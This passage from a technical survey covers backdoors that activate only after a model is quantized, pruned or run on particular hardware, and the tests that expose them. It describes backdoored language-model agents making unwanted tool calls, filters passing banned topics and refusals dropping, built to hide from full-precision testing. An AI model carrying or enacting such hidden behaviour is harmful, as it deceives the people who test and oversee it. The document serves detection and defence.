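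At full precision, none of the six models gave the target output on triggered inputs. After quantization, the attack success rate was between 76% and 100%. These figures are for whichever of three formats had the highest rate for each model and task, so the rate would be lower in some deployments. In the advertising case, the trigger is the name of a travel company, which ordinary users type and a tester could enter by chance. The trigger phrases in the other two cases are artificial, but they still work after some rewording. In one model, the phrase for the reporting tool worked 90% of the time as written and 79% of the time after the sentence around it was fully paraphrased.

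The attacker doesn't need access to the user's prompt. Liu and Yan placed the trigger in text that a tool returned to the agent, and the compressed 9-billion-parameter model made the unwanted call in 30 out of 30 runs. It made no such calls in 30 runs without the trigger, and the original model made none even with the trigger.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much the trigger matters. They served one 9-billion-parameter model from the same files in two ways, at 16 bits and in NF4, and asked it to calculate the return on an investment. Without any trigger, the NF4 version called the reporting tool in 10 out of 10 runs, while the 16-bit version never called it. The benchmark had recorded no such calls without the trigger, but its trigger-free tests had not offered the model the reporting tool, whereas the served agent always had its full list of tools. Testers should therefore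 give a compressed agent every tool it will have in use, because ordinary prompts may then expose a backdoor that seems to need a secret phrase.

Crude versions of the attack are easy to catch. When Liu and Yan applied the 2024 method directly, the compressed agent made nearly five tool calls on average when only one was correct. Their improved version averaged 1.8 calls and still made too many in 22% of cases, which a careful functional test could detect.

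*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* describes an intermediate case, QHijack-LoRA, which uses a malicious adapter on a trusted base model. The attack needs no special phrase, but it affects only one kind of input. In the three test cases, a content filter passes requests on a banned topic, a financial classifier labels negative news as neutral, and a tool-calling model replaces one specific function with another.

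With the base model at full precision, the three adapters gave the attacker's answer on 0% to 7.33% of the targeted inputs, within 1.33 percentage points of the clean adapters they came from. After 4-bit quantization of the base by five methods, they gave it on 47.67% to 100% of them. The attack is easier to find when more of the test prompts touch the targeted topic. If one prompt in a hundred does, and the attack works on 90% of those, each random prompt has a 0.9% chance of revealing it, and 20 random prompts would miss it 83% of the time. Twenty prompts on the right topic would almost certainly reveal it. Testers would try each banned category on a content filter, but fewer would think to test every function a tool-calling model can choose.

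| Study | Switch and formats | Pattern in the prompt | Behaviour, before → after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | Quantization: LLM.int8(), NF4, FP4 | None | Secure code 77.1–98.0% → 2.8–26.6%; refusals 0.7% → 23.4–39.1%; brand name 0.1% → 35.7–74.7% |
| Egashira and colleagues, GGUF | Quantization: k-quants, 2 to 6 bits | None | Secure code 99.7–100% → 13.5–20.0%; refusals 1.4–1.7% → 21.7–29.3%; brand name 0.6–0.7% → 48.5–86.9% |
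| Egashira and colleagues, pruning | Pruning: magnitude, Wanda, SparseGPT | None | Harmful requests answered 2.0–9.3% → 19.3–95.7%; refusals 0.5–2.1% → 21.4–98.7%; brand name 0.1–0.9% → 4.7–99.5% |
| Dardini and colleagues | Quantization: LLM.int8(), NF4 | None | Friend and foe swapped 0% → 55.96–85.02%; political slant shifts by 0.22–0.33 |
| Liu and Yan | Quantization: LLM.int8(), NF4, FP4 | Trigger phrase or company name | Unwanted tool calls, altered arguments or advertising 0% → 76–100% (best format) |
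| *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* | Quantization of the base: NF4, FP4, RTN, AWQ, GPTQ | A chosen topic, no fixed phrase | Attacker's decision 0–7.33% → 47.67–100% |

The GGUF row covers attacks on Llama 3.1 8B that target one format at a time. RTN is plain rounding to the nearest stored value, as in the earlier worked examples.

### Why an attack survives one format and fails in another

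The number of bits determines how many values a format can store, but not which ones, and the choice of values can affect whether a neuron fires. The toy neuron has four trigger weights of 0.26 and fires when their sum exceeds 1.1. If a 2-bit format stores 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, each weight rounds to 0.2, the sum is 0.8 and the neuron does not fire. If another 2-bit format stores 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, each weight rounds to 0.3, the sum is 1.2 and the neuron fires.

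The real 4-bit formats differ in the same way, so the NLLB-200 attack built for 8 bits could keep more than half its strength under NF4 but almost none under the other two. The result also depends on the model. When Dardini and colleagues made the same change of format with M2M100, the attack's success rate fell from 86.44% under LLM.int8() to 5.46% under NF4. In the two political models, NF4 removed the right-wing slant altogether.

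A deployer can't rely on such failures. By changing which parts of NLLB-200 they adjusted when hiding the behaviour, the researchers raised the attack's success rate under NF4 from 46.33% to 71.75%. The same change brought the rate for M2M100 to only 7.34%. All of these models have roughly a billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

Whether a backdoor works can depend as much on how the quantization method chooses the stored values as on the values themselves. Liu and Yan tested an agent built for the three Hugging Face formats on two other quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ. The backdoor succeeded 87% of the time with AWQ, which uses a calibration set to choose the scales and then rounds each weight separately. It never succeeded with GPTQ, which rounds the weights in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for each error, so the value stored for one weight depends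 on the others.

When Liu and Yan applied GPTQ to the model as it was before they hid the backdoor, the backdoor still worked, so GPTQ itself had not removed the harmful behaviour. The small changes that hide the backdoor at full precision also alter what GPTQ stores, which makes the compressed model harmless too.

GPTQ can still be unsafe. In the GGUF study, Egashira and colleagues rebuilt their attack for GPTQ on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the share of secure code fell from 96.0% to 42.6%. When they rebuilt the McDonald's attack the same way, the brand name appeared only 1.1% of the time. With HQQ, another quantizer, secure code fell from 88.4% to 13.0% and the brand name again barely appeared. The same quantizer can therefore block one behaviour and let another through, so testing for one is weak evidence about the other.

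Adapter attacks transfer for a different reason, because the attacker cannot change the weights that the deployer rounds. QHijack-LoRA reacts to the rounding errors in the base model. Two quantizers can produce errors of similar size but in quite different patterns across the weights. An adapter trained only on NF4's pattern succeeded on 91.67% to 100% of targeted inputs under NF4, but on at most 42.67% under the other four methods. Training on all five patterns produced the much broader attack in the table.

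Even the settings of a single method can change the pattern of errors. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* reports that a new calibration sample hardly affected AWQ's errors and lowered the attack success rate by at most about 7 percentage points. With GPTQ, a new sample cut the tool-calling attack's success rate from 96.8% to as little as 32.8%. The same adapters had success rates of 40.33% to 77.80% under three 4-bit toolkits not used in their training, but only 12.05% to 15.67% under LLM.int8(), perhaps because 8-bit rounding errors are much smaller.

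The order of steps also matters. Some deployers merge an adapter into the base model and then quantize the result, instead of quantizing the base alone. After merging, the success rates for the content filter and the tool-calling model ranged from 1.6% to 98.4%, depending on the quantizer. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of quantizer, settings, calibration set and order of steps that was tested, and a deployer who changes any of them needs to test again.

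### The same weights on two kinds of chip

Testing the exact compressed file may still not be enough. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), a demonstration by the security company CertiK, researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, a coding assistant with permission to run commands on the computer. The Calculator app opened when the model behind Codex ran on a Mac, but when the model ran on an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in data centres, the assistant only replied politely. The weight files were identical, and the model's calculations never checked the device's name.

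The difference comes from how the two machines handle extremely small numbers. The model used bf16, a 16-bit number format that can represent values as small as 2⁻¹³³, but some systems treat the smallest values as zero. CertiK doubled 4,096 values of plus or minus 2⁻¹³⁰ on both machines. The A100 got every answer right, and the Mac returned zero every time.

CertiK first trained the model to request the tool, then trained a gate inside the network to suppress the request. The gate depends on the tiny numbers, so it works on the A100 and fails on the Mac. In pruning attacks, too, the harmful behaviour is present from the start, and deployment removes whatever was suppressing it.

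Other researchers had reached similar results earlier in the year. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in language models that the deployment platform switches on, whatever the input. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that one classifier can give the same input different labels on different graphics chips. This happens because chips group long sums differently, which changes the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds after each step, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. When a model is close to the boundary between two answers, such a difference can change which one it gives.

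Compression is thus one of several deployment conditions that an attacker can use to activate a backdoor. A company that tests its 4-bit model only on a data-centre chip could miss a backdoor that activates when the model runs on customers' laptops.

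## Telling intended from malicious output changes, and measuring both

Because harmless drift changes some answers in any compressed model, the deployer has to decide which differences are acceptable, preferably before seeing any results.

### Writing the tolerance down first

An intended change is one the deployer accepted in advance in exchange for a smaller model. Such changes stay within a stated tolerance, are scattered over many inputs, and do not favour any one output. A malicious change is one an attacker chose. It is systematic and usually depends on a condition, such as a trigger, a topic or a particular chip.

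A written tolerance might allow accuracy to fall by at most 0.5 percentage points overall and 2 points in any class, allow at most 3% of answers to change, and forbid a tool-calling model from ever making a payment nobody asked for. These numbers are only illustrative, because an app that sorts holiday photos can tolerate far more changed labels than a system that reads traffic signs.

Choosing the tolerance after seeing the results is risky, because almost any result can then be explained away and even specialists guess wrong about what is normal. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* predicted, before analysing its data, that an 8-bit format called FP8 would change no more decisions than restarting the server. In the 9-billion-parameter model it tested, restarting the 16-bit version changed none of 2,400 decisions, while FP8 changed 51.

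A strict tolerance can expose an attack before compression. The tampered language models built by Dardini and colleagues scored 4 to 7 percentage points lower at full precision on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A buyer who knew the untampered score and tolerated a loss of at most 2 points would have rejected them. But attacks don't always reduce accuracy this much, and the image classifiers of Ma and colleagues lost almost none.

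Measuring a model's outputs cannot reveal intent. If a compressed model gives the same wrong label to nearly every image with a white square in the corner, and the original does not, it is reasonable to infer that somebody planned this, because there is no reason to expect ordinary rounding errors to favor one label. The outputs still don't show who planned it, and the publisher may be a victim of contaminated training data. A deliberate change can also look accidental. When Hong and colleagues changed the label of one chosen image, the result looked like a single ordinary flip.

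### What a change in accuracy hides

A tester who has both models can sort the test inputs into four groups.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model right** | a | b |
| **Original model wrong** | c | d |

With N inputs in total, the change in accuracy is (c − b) / N, so even large losses leave accuracy unchanged if the gains are equally large. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if the two models have accuracies A and B, the share of inputs both get right can be anything from A + B − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of A and B.

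For example, one of Ma and colleagues' backdoored models, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, had a clean accuracy of 93.93% at full precision and 93.47% at 8 bits. On 10,000 test images, correct answers fell from 9,393 to 9,347, a net loss of 46. By the formula, both models were right on between 8,740 and 9,347 images. From the two accuracies, we can conclude only that between 46 and 653 images went from right to wrong, and up to 607 went from wrong to right.

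The same network without a backdoor classified only 5 fewer images correctly after quantization, falling from 93.44% to 93.39%. The backdoored model lost 46, but it was more accurate than the clean one at both precisions. In another backdoored model, a VGG16 that classifies handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 99.27% to 99.55% after quantization. No threshold on the change in accuracy would separate the backdoored models from the clean ones.

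Ma and colleagues do not report which images changed. The two splits below are invented, and both give the ResNet18 model's net loss of 46.

| Invented split | Right → wrong | Wrong → right | Wrong → another wrong answer | All flips | Labels of the newly wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 146 | 100 | 40 | 286 | 10 to 25 images in each class |
| Steered | 146 | 100 | 40 | 286 | 130 "airplane", 16 others |

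Both splits have the same accuracy and the same flip rate, 2.86%. They differ only in the labels the model gives to the newly wrong images. The steered split needs an explanation before anyone deploys the model. However, the scattered split does not rule out a backdoor. The test images do not contain the trigger, so a model with a compression-conditioned backdoor will probably show scattered flips in this test.

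### How many answers change without an attack

The flip rate is the share of test inputs that flip, but definitions of a flip vary. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, count only changes between right and wrong. By that definition, each of the invented splits has 246 flips, not 286. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the paper's own multiple-choice figures by 20% to 40%.

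One study used seven tasks to compare 16-bit chat models with versions made by six quantization schemes. Accuracy generally stayed within 2 percentage points of the 16-bit models' accuracy, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Larger models tended to flip less, but a 70-billion-parameter model still changed 3% to 8% of its answers at 4 bits.

The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a good model has more right answers to lose than wrong answers to fix, and a right answer can go wrong in several ways. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the top margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's best and second-best answers. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter model had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. With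 four options, a changed wrong answer would become right about a third of the time by chance, and the actual rate is usually somewhat higher.

Harmless flips therefore occur mostly on inputs where the original model was unsure. A changed answer deserves more attention if the original model was confident, especially if several such answers change to the same output.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) provides further evidence that ordinary compression has no preferred direction. It covers 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. When the top two candidate words were close, compression narrowed the gap between them about as often as it widened it (the median share of narrowing was 0.504). An attacker, by contrast, makes the rounding errors add up in one direction.

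Some decisions flip for reasons unrelated to compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured how many of 2,400 decisions flipped when the researchers changed something else about how two models ran.

| What changed | Share of decisions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Server restarted, same settings | 0–0.92% |
| Different serving program, at 16 bits | 0.25–0.67% |
| Different batch size | 0.33–0.62% |
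| Different code for one type of layer | 0.42–0.58% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.88–2.12% |
| 4-bit quantization | 3.50–5.79% |

If a tester runs the original in one program and the compressed model in another, some of the flips will come from the change of program. It is better to run both in the same program and restart each at least once, to measure how many decisions flip between runs of the same model. The 4-bit effects were clearly larger than those from all the other sources, but some 8-bit effects were not. In the 9-billion-parameter model, one 8-bit format flipped 21 decisions, and restarting a 4-bit version flipped 20.

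The paper also reports a real split to compare with the invented ones. Of the 1,000 decisions that changed in the 4-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. The net loss was only six correct answers out of 31,275.

Harmless changes are not always spread evenly, though. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and quantized them to 8 bits. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.68% to 76.46%, but accuracy in 119 classes changed significantly more or less than the average. About 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the study's 5% significance threshold by chance, so the true number is probably nearer 70. Pruning affected far more classes, reaching 637 when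 90% of the weights were removed.

The images most sensitive to pruning were often hard for people too. In a study with 85 participants, 43.55% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of other images. The sensitive images were also more likely to show several objects or to have a wrong label. Damage concentrated in a few classes therefore does not prove an attack. A tester should check the affected images for similar categories and wrong labels, which could be an innocent explanation.

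### How far the probabilities move

A model can go from 90% sure of an answer to 55% sure without a flip. To catch such shifts, testers compare the probabilities that the two models give to every possible output. Let p(v) be the original model's probability for output v and q(v) the compressed model's. Two common measures of the distance between them are

KL divergence = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

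total variation = ½ · Σ | p(v) − q(v) |

where each sum runs over all the outputs. Testers then average the result over many inputs or, for a language model, over many positions in a text.

Suppose the original model gives two possible answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the compressed model gives them 45% and 55%, the answer flips. Total variation is 0.15 and KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is about 0.045. Now suppose the original gives 90% and 10%, and the compressed model 75% and 25%. Total variation is again 0.15 and KL divergence is higher, about 0.072, but the answer stays the same.

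Total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence. In Felicio's data, the flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the values lay between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore means that roughly 3% of the model's next-word choices have changed. KL divergence has no fixed ratio to the flip rate, because it depends heavily on how the changes are spread through the text. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different originals and datasets, the model with the lower KL divergence had changed more decisions in 10.8% of pairs, while the model with the lower total variation had done so in 1.3%. Within a single original and dataset, KL divergence ranked nearly all pairs correctly.

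Neither measure shows whether the changes do any harm. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the amount of change from its direction:

new score = old score + V · (2u − 1) / N

Here V is the number of inputs whose answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and u is the share of those changes that were improvements. In the invented splits, V is 246 and u is 100/246, which gives the net loss of 46. The researchers tested 28 quantized versions of a 35-billion-parameter model. Among the 17 closest to the original, KL divergence tracked V closely (a rank correlation of 0.94) but had no correlation with benchmark scores. In an extreme case from Felicio, two pruned versions of one model had the same KL divergence on maths problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8.

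Averages can also hide a backdoor. Total variation cannot exceed 1 for any single input, so one triggered input among 10,000 raises the average by at most 0.0001. Checking the inputs with the largest divergence as well as the mean helps, but only if the test set includes a triggered input.

The software used to measure KL divergence can also give wrong results. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) examines a standard function in PyTorch, a major machine learning library. For two 8-bit models that were very close to their original, the function understated the average KL divergence by 19.0% and 4.4%. With one common setting, it returned exactly zero, which a tester could easily mistake for a perfect match.

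### Measuring with the trigger present

A tester who knows or suspects a trigger can add it to test inputs from outside the target class and run them through the original and compressed models. The tester can then measure each model's attack success rate and its accuracy on triggered inputs, which is the share it still gets right. The gap in attack success rate is the compressed model's rate minus the original's.

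CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so 9,000 are outside the target class. The results for the ResNet18 model were as follows.

| | Original | 8-bit model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images classified correctly, of 10,000 | 9,393 (93.93%) | 9,347 (93.47%) | −46 |
| Triggered images given the target label, of 9,000 | about 57 (0.63%) | about 8,974 (99.71%) | about +8,917 |

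Ma and colleagues do not say that they left out the target class when measuring attack success, but a rate as low as 0.63% before quantization implies that they did. After quantization, only about 26 triggered images escaped the target label, so accuracy on triggered images was at most 0.29%. The attack success rate rose by 99.08 percentage points, while clean accuracy fell by less than half a point.

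Low accuracy on triggered inputs is weaker evidence of a backdoor than a high attack success rate, because a patch that covers part of a road sign can make any model misread it. Testers can check for this by adding a different patch of the same size. If accuracy falls just as much and the wrong answers vary, the original patch is probably just hiding part of the picture. Attack success rate avoids this problem by counting only the attacker's target output. A tester who doesn't know the target can count how often each output appears and look at the most common one.

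An ordinary backdoor that survives compression does not show up in the gap between the two rates. Pandey and Ye's white-square trigger worked equally well on traffic signs before and after 8-bit quantization, so the gap was zero. The tester needs to look at both rates, not just the gap. All of these measures depend on having the right trigger. With the wrong one, a backdoored model can look like a clean one at either precision.

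### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a tester runs N independent clean inputs through the compressed model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N. For 10,000 inputs, the limit is 0.03%.

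*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the flip rate when it finds no flips in 2,400 decisions, slightly higher than the 0.125% given by 3/N. Its limit is higher because its method allows for error on both sides of the estimate, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side instead of 5%.

The limit on the failure rate is weaker for any one part of the test set than for the whole. The German traffic-sign data that Ma and colleagues used has 12,630 test images in 43 classes, an average of about 294 per class. With no failures on any of them, the overall failure rate would be below 0.024%, but the limit for a class of average size would be about 1%. A deployer who cares most about stop signs should collect more images of them.

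The calculation also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, but attackers choose their inputs deliberately. If none of the 10,000 test photographs has a white square in the corner, the model can get a perfect score and still have a backdoor that works every time someone adds that square. Testing ten times as many clean photographs would lower the limit to 0.003%, but it still wouldn't test how the model responds to white squares.

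The same formula works for a specific suspected trigger. If the tester adds the trigger to 300 suitable images and never sees the target output, the tester can be 95% confident that its attack success rate is below 1%, but this result doesn't cover other triggers.

### When safety behaviour shifts and nobody attacked

Some changes fit neither definition. They are systematic and unwelcome, but nobody chose them.

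Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their ordinary 4-bit versions and found significant shifts in two of them, in opposite directions. When given the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 18.0% of the time at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to an automated judge. Human labels also showed an increase, with a larger but very uncertain estimate. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. On prompts written to get round its refusals, it complied 45.0% of the time at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its judgement had not improved.

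To tell a real shift from noise, Kaya looked only at the prompts on which the original and 4-bit versions behaved differently. Llama had 67 such prompts. Only the original complied on 54 of them, and only the 4-bit version complied on the other 13. If quantization were equally likely to change behaviour in either direction, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a million tries. The 8-bit versions changed the judged behaviour on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts in the test with supplied openings, but the changes nearly cancelled out and the overall rate did not shift significantly.

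Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise, moved the models in either direction, with an average close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated shift. Llama still shifted by 5.8 percentage points when the errors were halved. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, as in a deliberate attack, although here the pattern was accidental. Another 4-bit format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, shifted neither model, so a deployer has to compare each compressed version with its own original.

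A deployer can reject such a model without proving an attack. If the deployer allows compliance with harmful requests to rise by at most 2 percentage points, the 4-bit Qwen model fails. The size of the shift gives some clue to intent. In the four chat models that Egashira and colleagues attacked, 4-bit quantization raised compliance by more than 60 percentage points, far more than the shifts Kaya found. But a weak or partly failed attack could produce a shift of 6 points, and the outputs alone would not distinguish it from an accident.

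A model's refusal rate, like its accuracy, can stay nearly the same while individual responses change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies the compression of a language model's cache, the intermediate values it stores and reuses as it writes. With a 4-bit cache, the refusal rate of DeepSeek-7B on 320 harmful requests fell only from 51.9% to 49.7%, but the model answered 13.3% of the requests it had previously refused (about 22) and refused about 15 that it had previously answered. A tolerance for a safety-critical model should therefore limit lost refusals as well as the change in the overall rate.

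### When the owner planted the pattern

Ma and colleagues note that developers have also used backdoors as watermarks, to protect their ownership of a model. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to secret inputs. If the owner later finds a suspected copy, they can send it those inputs and check whether it gives the same answers.

In tests, a watermark looks just like a backdoor because both produce a systematic output that somebody chose and that depends on a secret condition. They differ in their purpose and in what the unusual output can do, and an attack success rate measures neither. A watermark that puts a meaningless label on a few abstract images may be harmless, but one that makes a door lock accept a stranger's face is dangerous even if the owner's reasons are honest.

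The gap between how often the pattern works in the original model and in the compressed one is some evidence of whether it is a watermark. An owner who wants to recognise stolen copies has good reason to make a watermark work in the original and to hope that it survives compression, which would give high rates in both models and a small gap. A pattern that works only after compression is harder to explain as a watermark, although an owner could conceivably want to detect compressed copies specifically. A deployer who finds such a pattern can ask the publisher about it, but should test the answer. If the publisher hands over the secret inputs, the deployer can check what they do and then decide whether to give written acceptance of that behaviour.

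### When one user's input affects another's output

Servers often save time by processing several users' requests in one batch. Each user's output should depend only on that user's input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that labels each user's data and follows the labels through the model's operations. If one user's output ends up with another user's label, the model can leak information between them.

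The tool found leaks in 269 of 1,680 model files from Hugging Face and proved that 361 were free of them for the input sizes tested. It did neither for the rest. The leaks came from dynamic quantization, which sets the range of the activations while the model runs. In these files, one operation took the smallest and largest values across the whole batch, so all users in the batch shared one scale.

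Suppose the largest activation in a batch is 2.55. An 8-bit scale with 255 steps then has a step size of 0.01, and an activation of 0.34 in Alice's request stays at 0.34. If Bob's request joins the batch and contains an activation of 25.5, the step size becomes 0.1 and Alice's 0.34 rounds to 0.3. Her result now depends slightly on what Bob sent, and by watching these changes she might learn something about his request.

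Küchler and colleagues consider these leaks unintended and potentially difficult to exploit. But Foerster (2026) argues in *Quantamination* that if dynamic quantization is badly implemented or configured, an attacker in the same batch could in theory recover some or all of other users' data.

The same kind of leak can also be deliberate. Küchler and colleagues built backdoors into the structure of language models so that a trigger in one user's prompt copies another user's output to the attacker, or replaces that output with text the attacker chose. Both kinds of leak break the rule that users in a batch must not affect each other. The deliberate version's trigger, and its extra operations that serve no other purpose, are much better evidence of intent than the leak itself.

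None of the output measures above is designed to find either kind. A tester who sends inputs one at a time will never see a leak between users, however many they send. Batching the same input with different other inputs and comparing the results is a better test, but it can raise false alarms, because changing the batch size alone flipped up to 0.62% of decisions in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. Inspecting the model's operations, as Küchler and colleagues did, avoids that problem, and took less than 30 minutes for even the most complex models they analysed.

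## Reconstructing a trigger from the compressed model

A tester needs the right trigger to measure an attack success rate, but attackers keep their triggers secret. In an image classifier, the tester can search for one. For each label, the tester looks for the smallest input change that makes the model give that label to every image. Researchers call this trigger reconstruction.

Trigger reconstruction works because a backdoor is a shortcut to one label. To make a clean model label every photograph "frog", a pattern has to outweigh whatever each photograph shows, which usually takes a large change. If a small patch is enough for "frog" while every other label requires changing much of the picture, "frog" is probably an attacker's target label.

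### How Neural Cleanse works

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), turned this idea into a procedure that several later methods follow. It describes a candidate trigger with two arrays the size of the image. The pattern δ contains colours. The mask m contains a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the image there. An image x with the candidate added is

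x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

For a white 3×3 square, the mask would be 1 at nine pixels and 0 everywhere else. The search then goes as follows.

1. Choose a class k, and start with an arbitrary mask and pattern.
2. Add the candidate to a batch of clean images, run them through the model g, and compute the loss, which is the average of ℓ(g(x′), k) plus λ · Σm. The first term falls as more images get the label k, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. The constant λ sets the balance between them.
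3. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change in each entry of m and δ. Adjust the entries slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. Pandey and Ye take 1,000 such steps for each class.
4. Record the size of the finished trigger, which is the sum of the mask's entries and roughly equals the number of pixels it replaces.
5. Do the same for every other class. CIFAR-10 needs ten searches and the German traffic signs need 43.

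A search can get stuck on a poor solution, so Tian and colleagues ran each search three times from different starting points and kept the smallest trigger.

The last stage looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. Its anomaly index is

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances between each class's trigger size and the median size. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Unlike a standard deviation, the MAD hardly changes if one class has an extreme value, so a backdoor cannot be masked by its own effect on the spread. The usual rule flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

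Pandey and Ye give some of the sizes for their full-precision CIFAR-10 model, in which class 0 was the attacker's target. (They add up the values of m · δ instead of m alone, so their sizes are not pixel counts.) Class 0 had a size of 215.6, class 1 had 296.5 and class 2 had 275.9. The median over all ten classes was 282.1 and the MAD was 15.4. For class 0, the index is

(282.1 − 215.6) / (1.4826 × 15.4) = 66.5 / 22.8 = 2.9

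Some software includes the factor of 1.4826 in the MAD it prints. If the 15.4 already includes it, the index is 66.5 / 15.4 = 4.3. Class 0 is above the threshold either way, while class 2 is below it with an index of at most 0.4.

The attacker's real trigger was nine white pixels, far too few to account for a size of 215.6, so the search identified the target class without recovering the trigger. The tester should add the reconstructed pattern to new images from other classes and count how many get the target label. If nearly all of them do, that is much stronger evidence than an index slightly above 2.

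### Why a threshold of 2 flags clean models

Tian and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, at the usual threshold, flagged 6 of 10 clean MobileNets (small networks designed for phones) trained on traffic signs as backdoored. Ma and colleagues describe an index above 2 as 95% confidence that the model has a backdoor, but that figure applies to a single class chosen in advance. Neural Cleanse tests every class and reports the most extreme one.

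If the sizes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the middle. Assuming the classes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.977⁴³ = 63%

for 43 classes, and about 21% for ten. Real trigger sizes need not follow a normal distribution, so this is only a rough guide, but it agrees well with six false alarms in ten. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole model, the threshold would have to be about 2.6 for ten classes and 3.0 for 43.

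The deployer can set a better threshold by training a few clean models with the same network and dataset, compressing them in the same way, and using their highest indices to judge what is normal.

### Why integer arithmetic stops the search

The search depends on the gradient, and rounding removes it. Suppose a compressed model rounds an activation to the nearest multiple of 0.1, and a candidate trigger brings that activation to 0.27. The model uses 0.3. If a slightly stronger mask raises the activation to 0.28, the model still uses 0.3, so its output doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero and gives no direction for changing the trigger to lower the loss. The rounded value jumps to 0.4 only when the activation reaches 0.35, and the gradient is undefined at that jump.

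In practice, the integer routines in many toolkits can run a model but cannot compute gradients through it, even where the gradient would be useful.

To solve this, the tester simulates the compressed model in floating point by multiplying each stored integer by its scale and putting the resulting weights into an ordinary floating-point network. If the compressed model also rounds its activations, the tester adds the same rounding and clipping to the simulation. When computing the gradient, the software treats each rounding step as if its output equalled its input. In the example, the simulated model still uses 0.3, but the gradient calculation assumes that raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output of the rounding step by 0.01, so the search has a gradient to follow. Quantization-aware training uses the same approximation, called the straight-through estimator.

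Trigger reconstruction changes the input and leaves the weights fixed, so a network with rounded weights and floating-point activations still has usable gradients. The tester needs the substitute only when the activations are rounded.

The substitute gradient is an approximation, so the tester should try the finished trigger on the actual compressed model, a test that requires no gradient. If the trigger works in the simulation but fails in the compressed model, the two may differ, for example in their activation ranges.

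Tian and colleagues suggested this remedy for Neural Cleanse but did not test it. Simulation can also be much faster. Ma and colleagues built a floating-point emulator of TensorFlow Lite's 8-bit arithmetic for their own training because the integer version ran very slowly on their computer. One pass through CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 took more than 83 hours with the integer version and about two minutes with the emulator.

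### Detectors trained on other models

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) uses only the suspect model's outputs, not its gradients, so it also works on an integer model. A tester trains many small clean and backdoored models, then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using their outputs on a set of query inputs. The classifier then scores the suspect model, and a higher score means that the model looks more like the backdoored examples.

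Most of the work in using MNTD is training the example models. Tian and colleagues trained 4,096 for each network and dataset, half of them backdoored. MNTD also doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so a tester who gets a high score has no trigger to try on the model.

The classifier can react to differences unrelated to backdoors. On traffic signs, Tian and colleagues found that it gave unusually low scores to clean models whose training had simulated compression. Models with a dormant backdoor, which had undergone the same kind of training, scored lower than ordinary clean models in the simpler version of the attack. A detector trained only on conventionally trained models may therefore misjudge models produced with quantization-aware training, whether or not they contain a backdoor.

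### Results before and after compression

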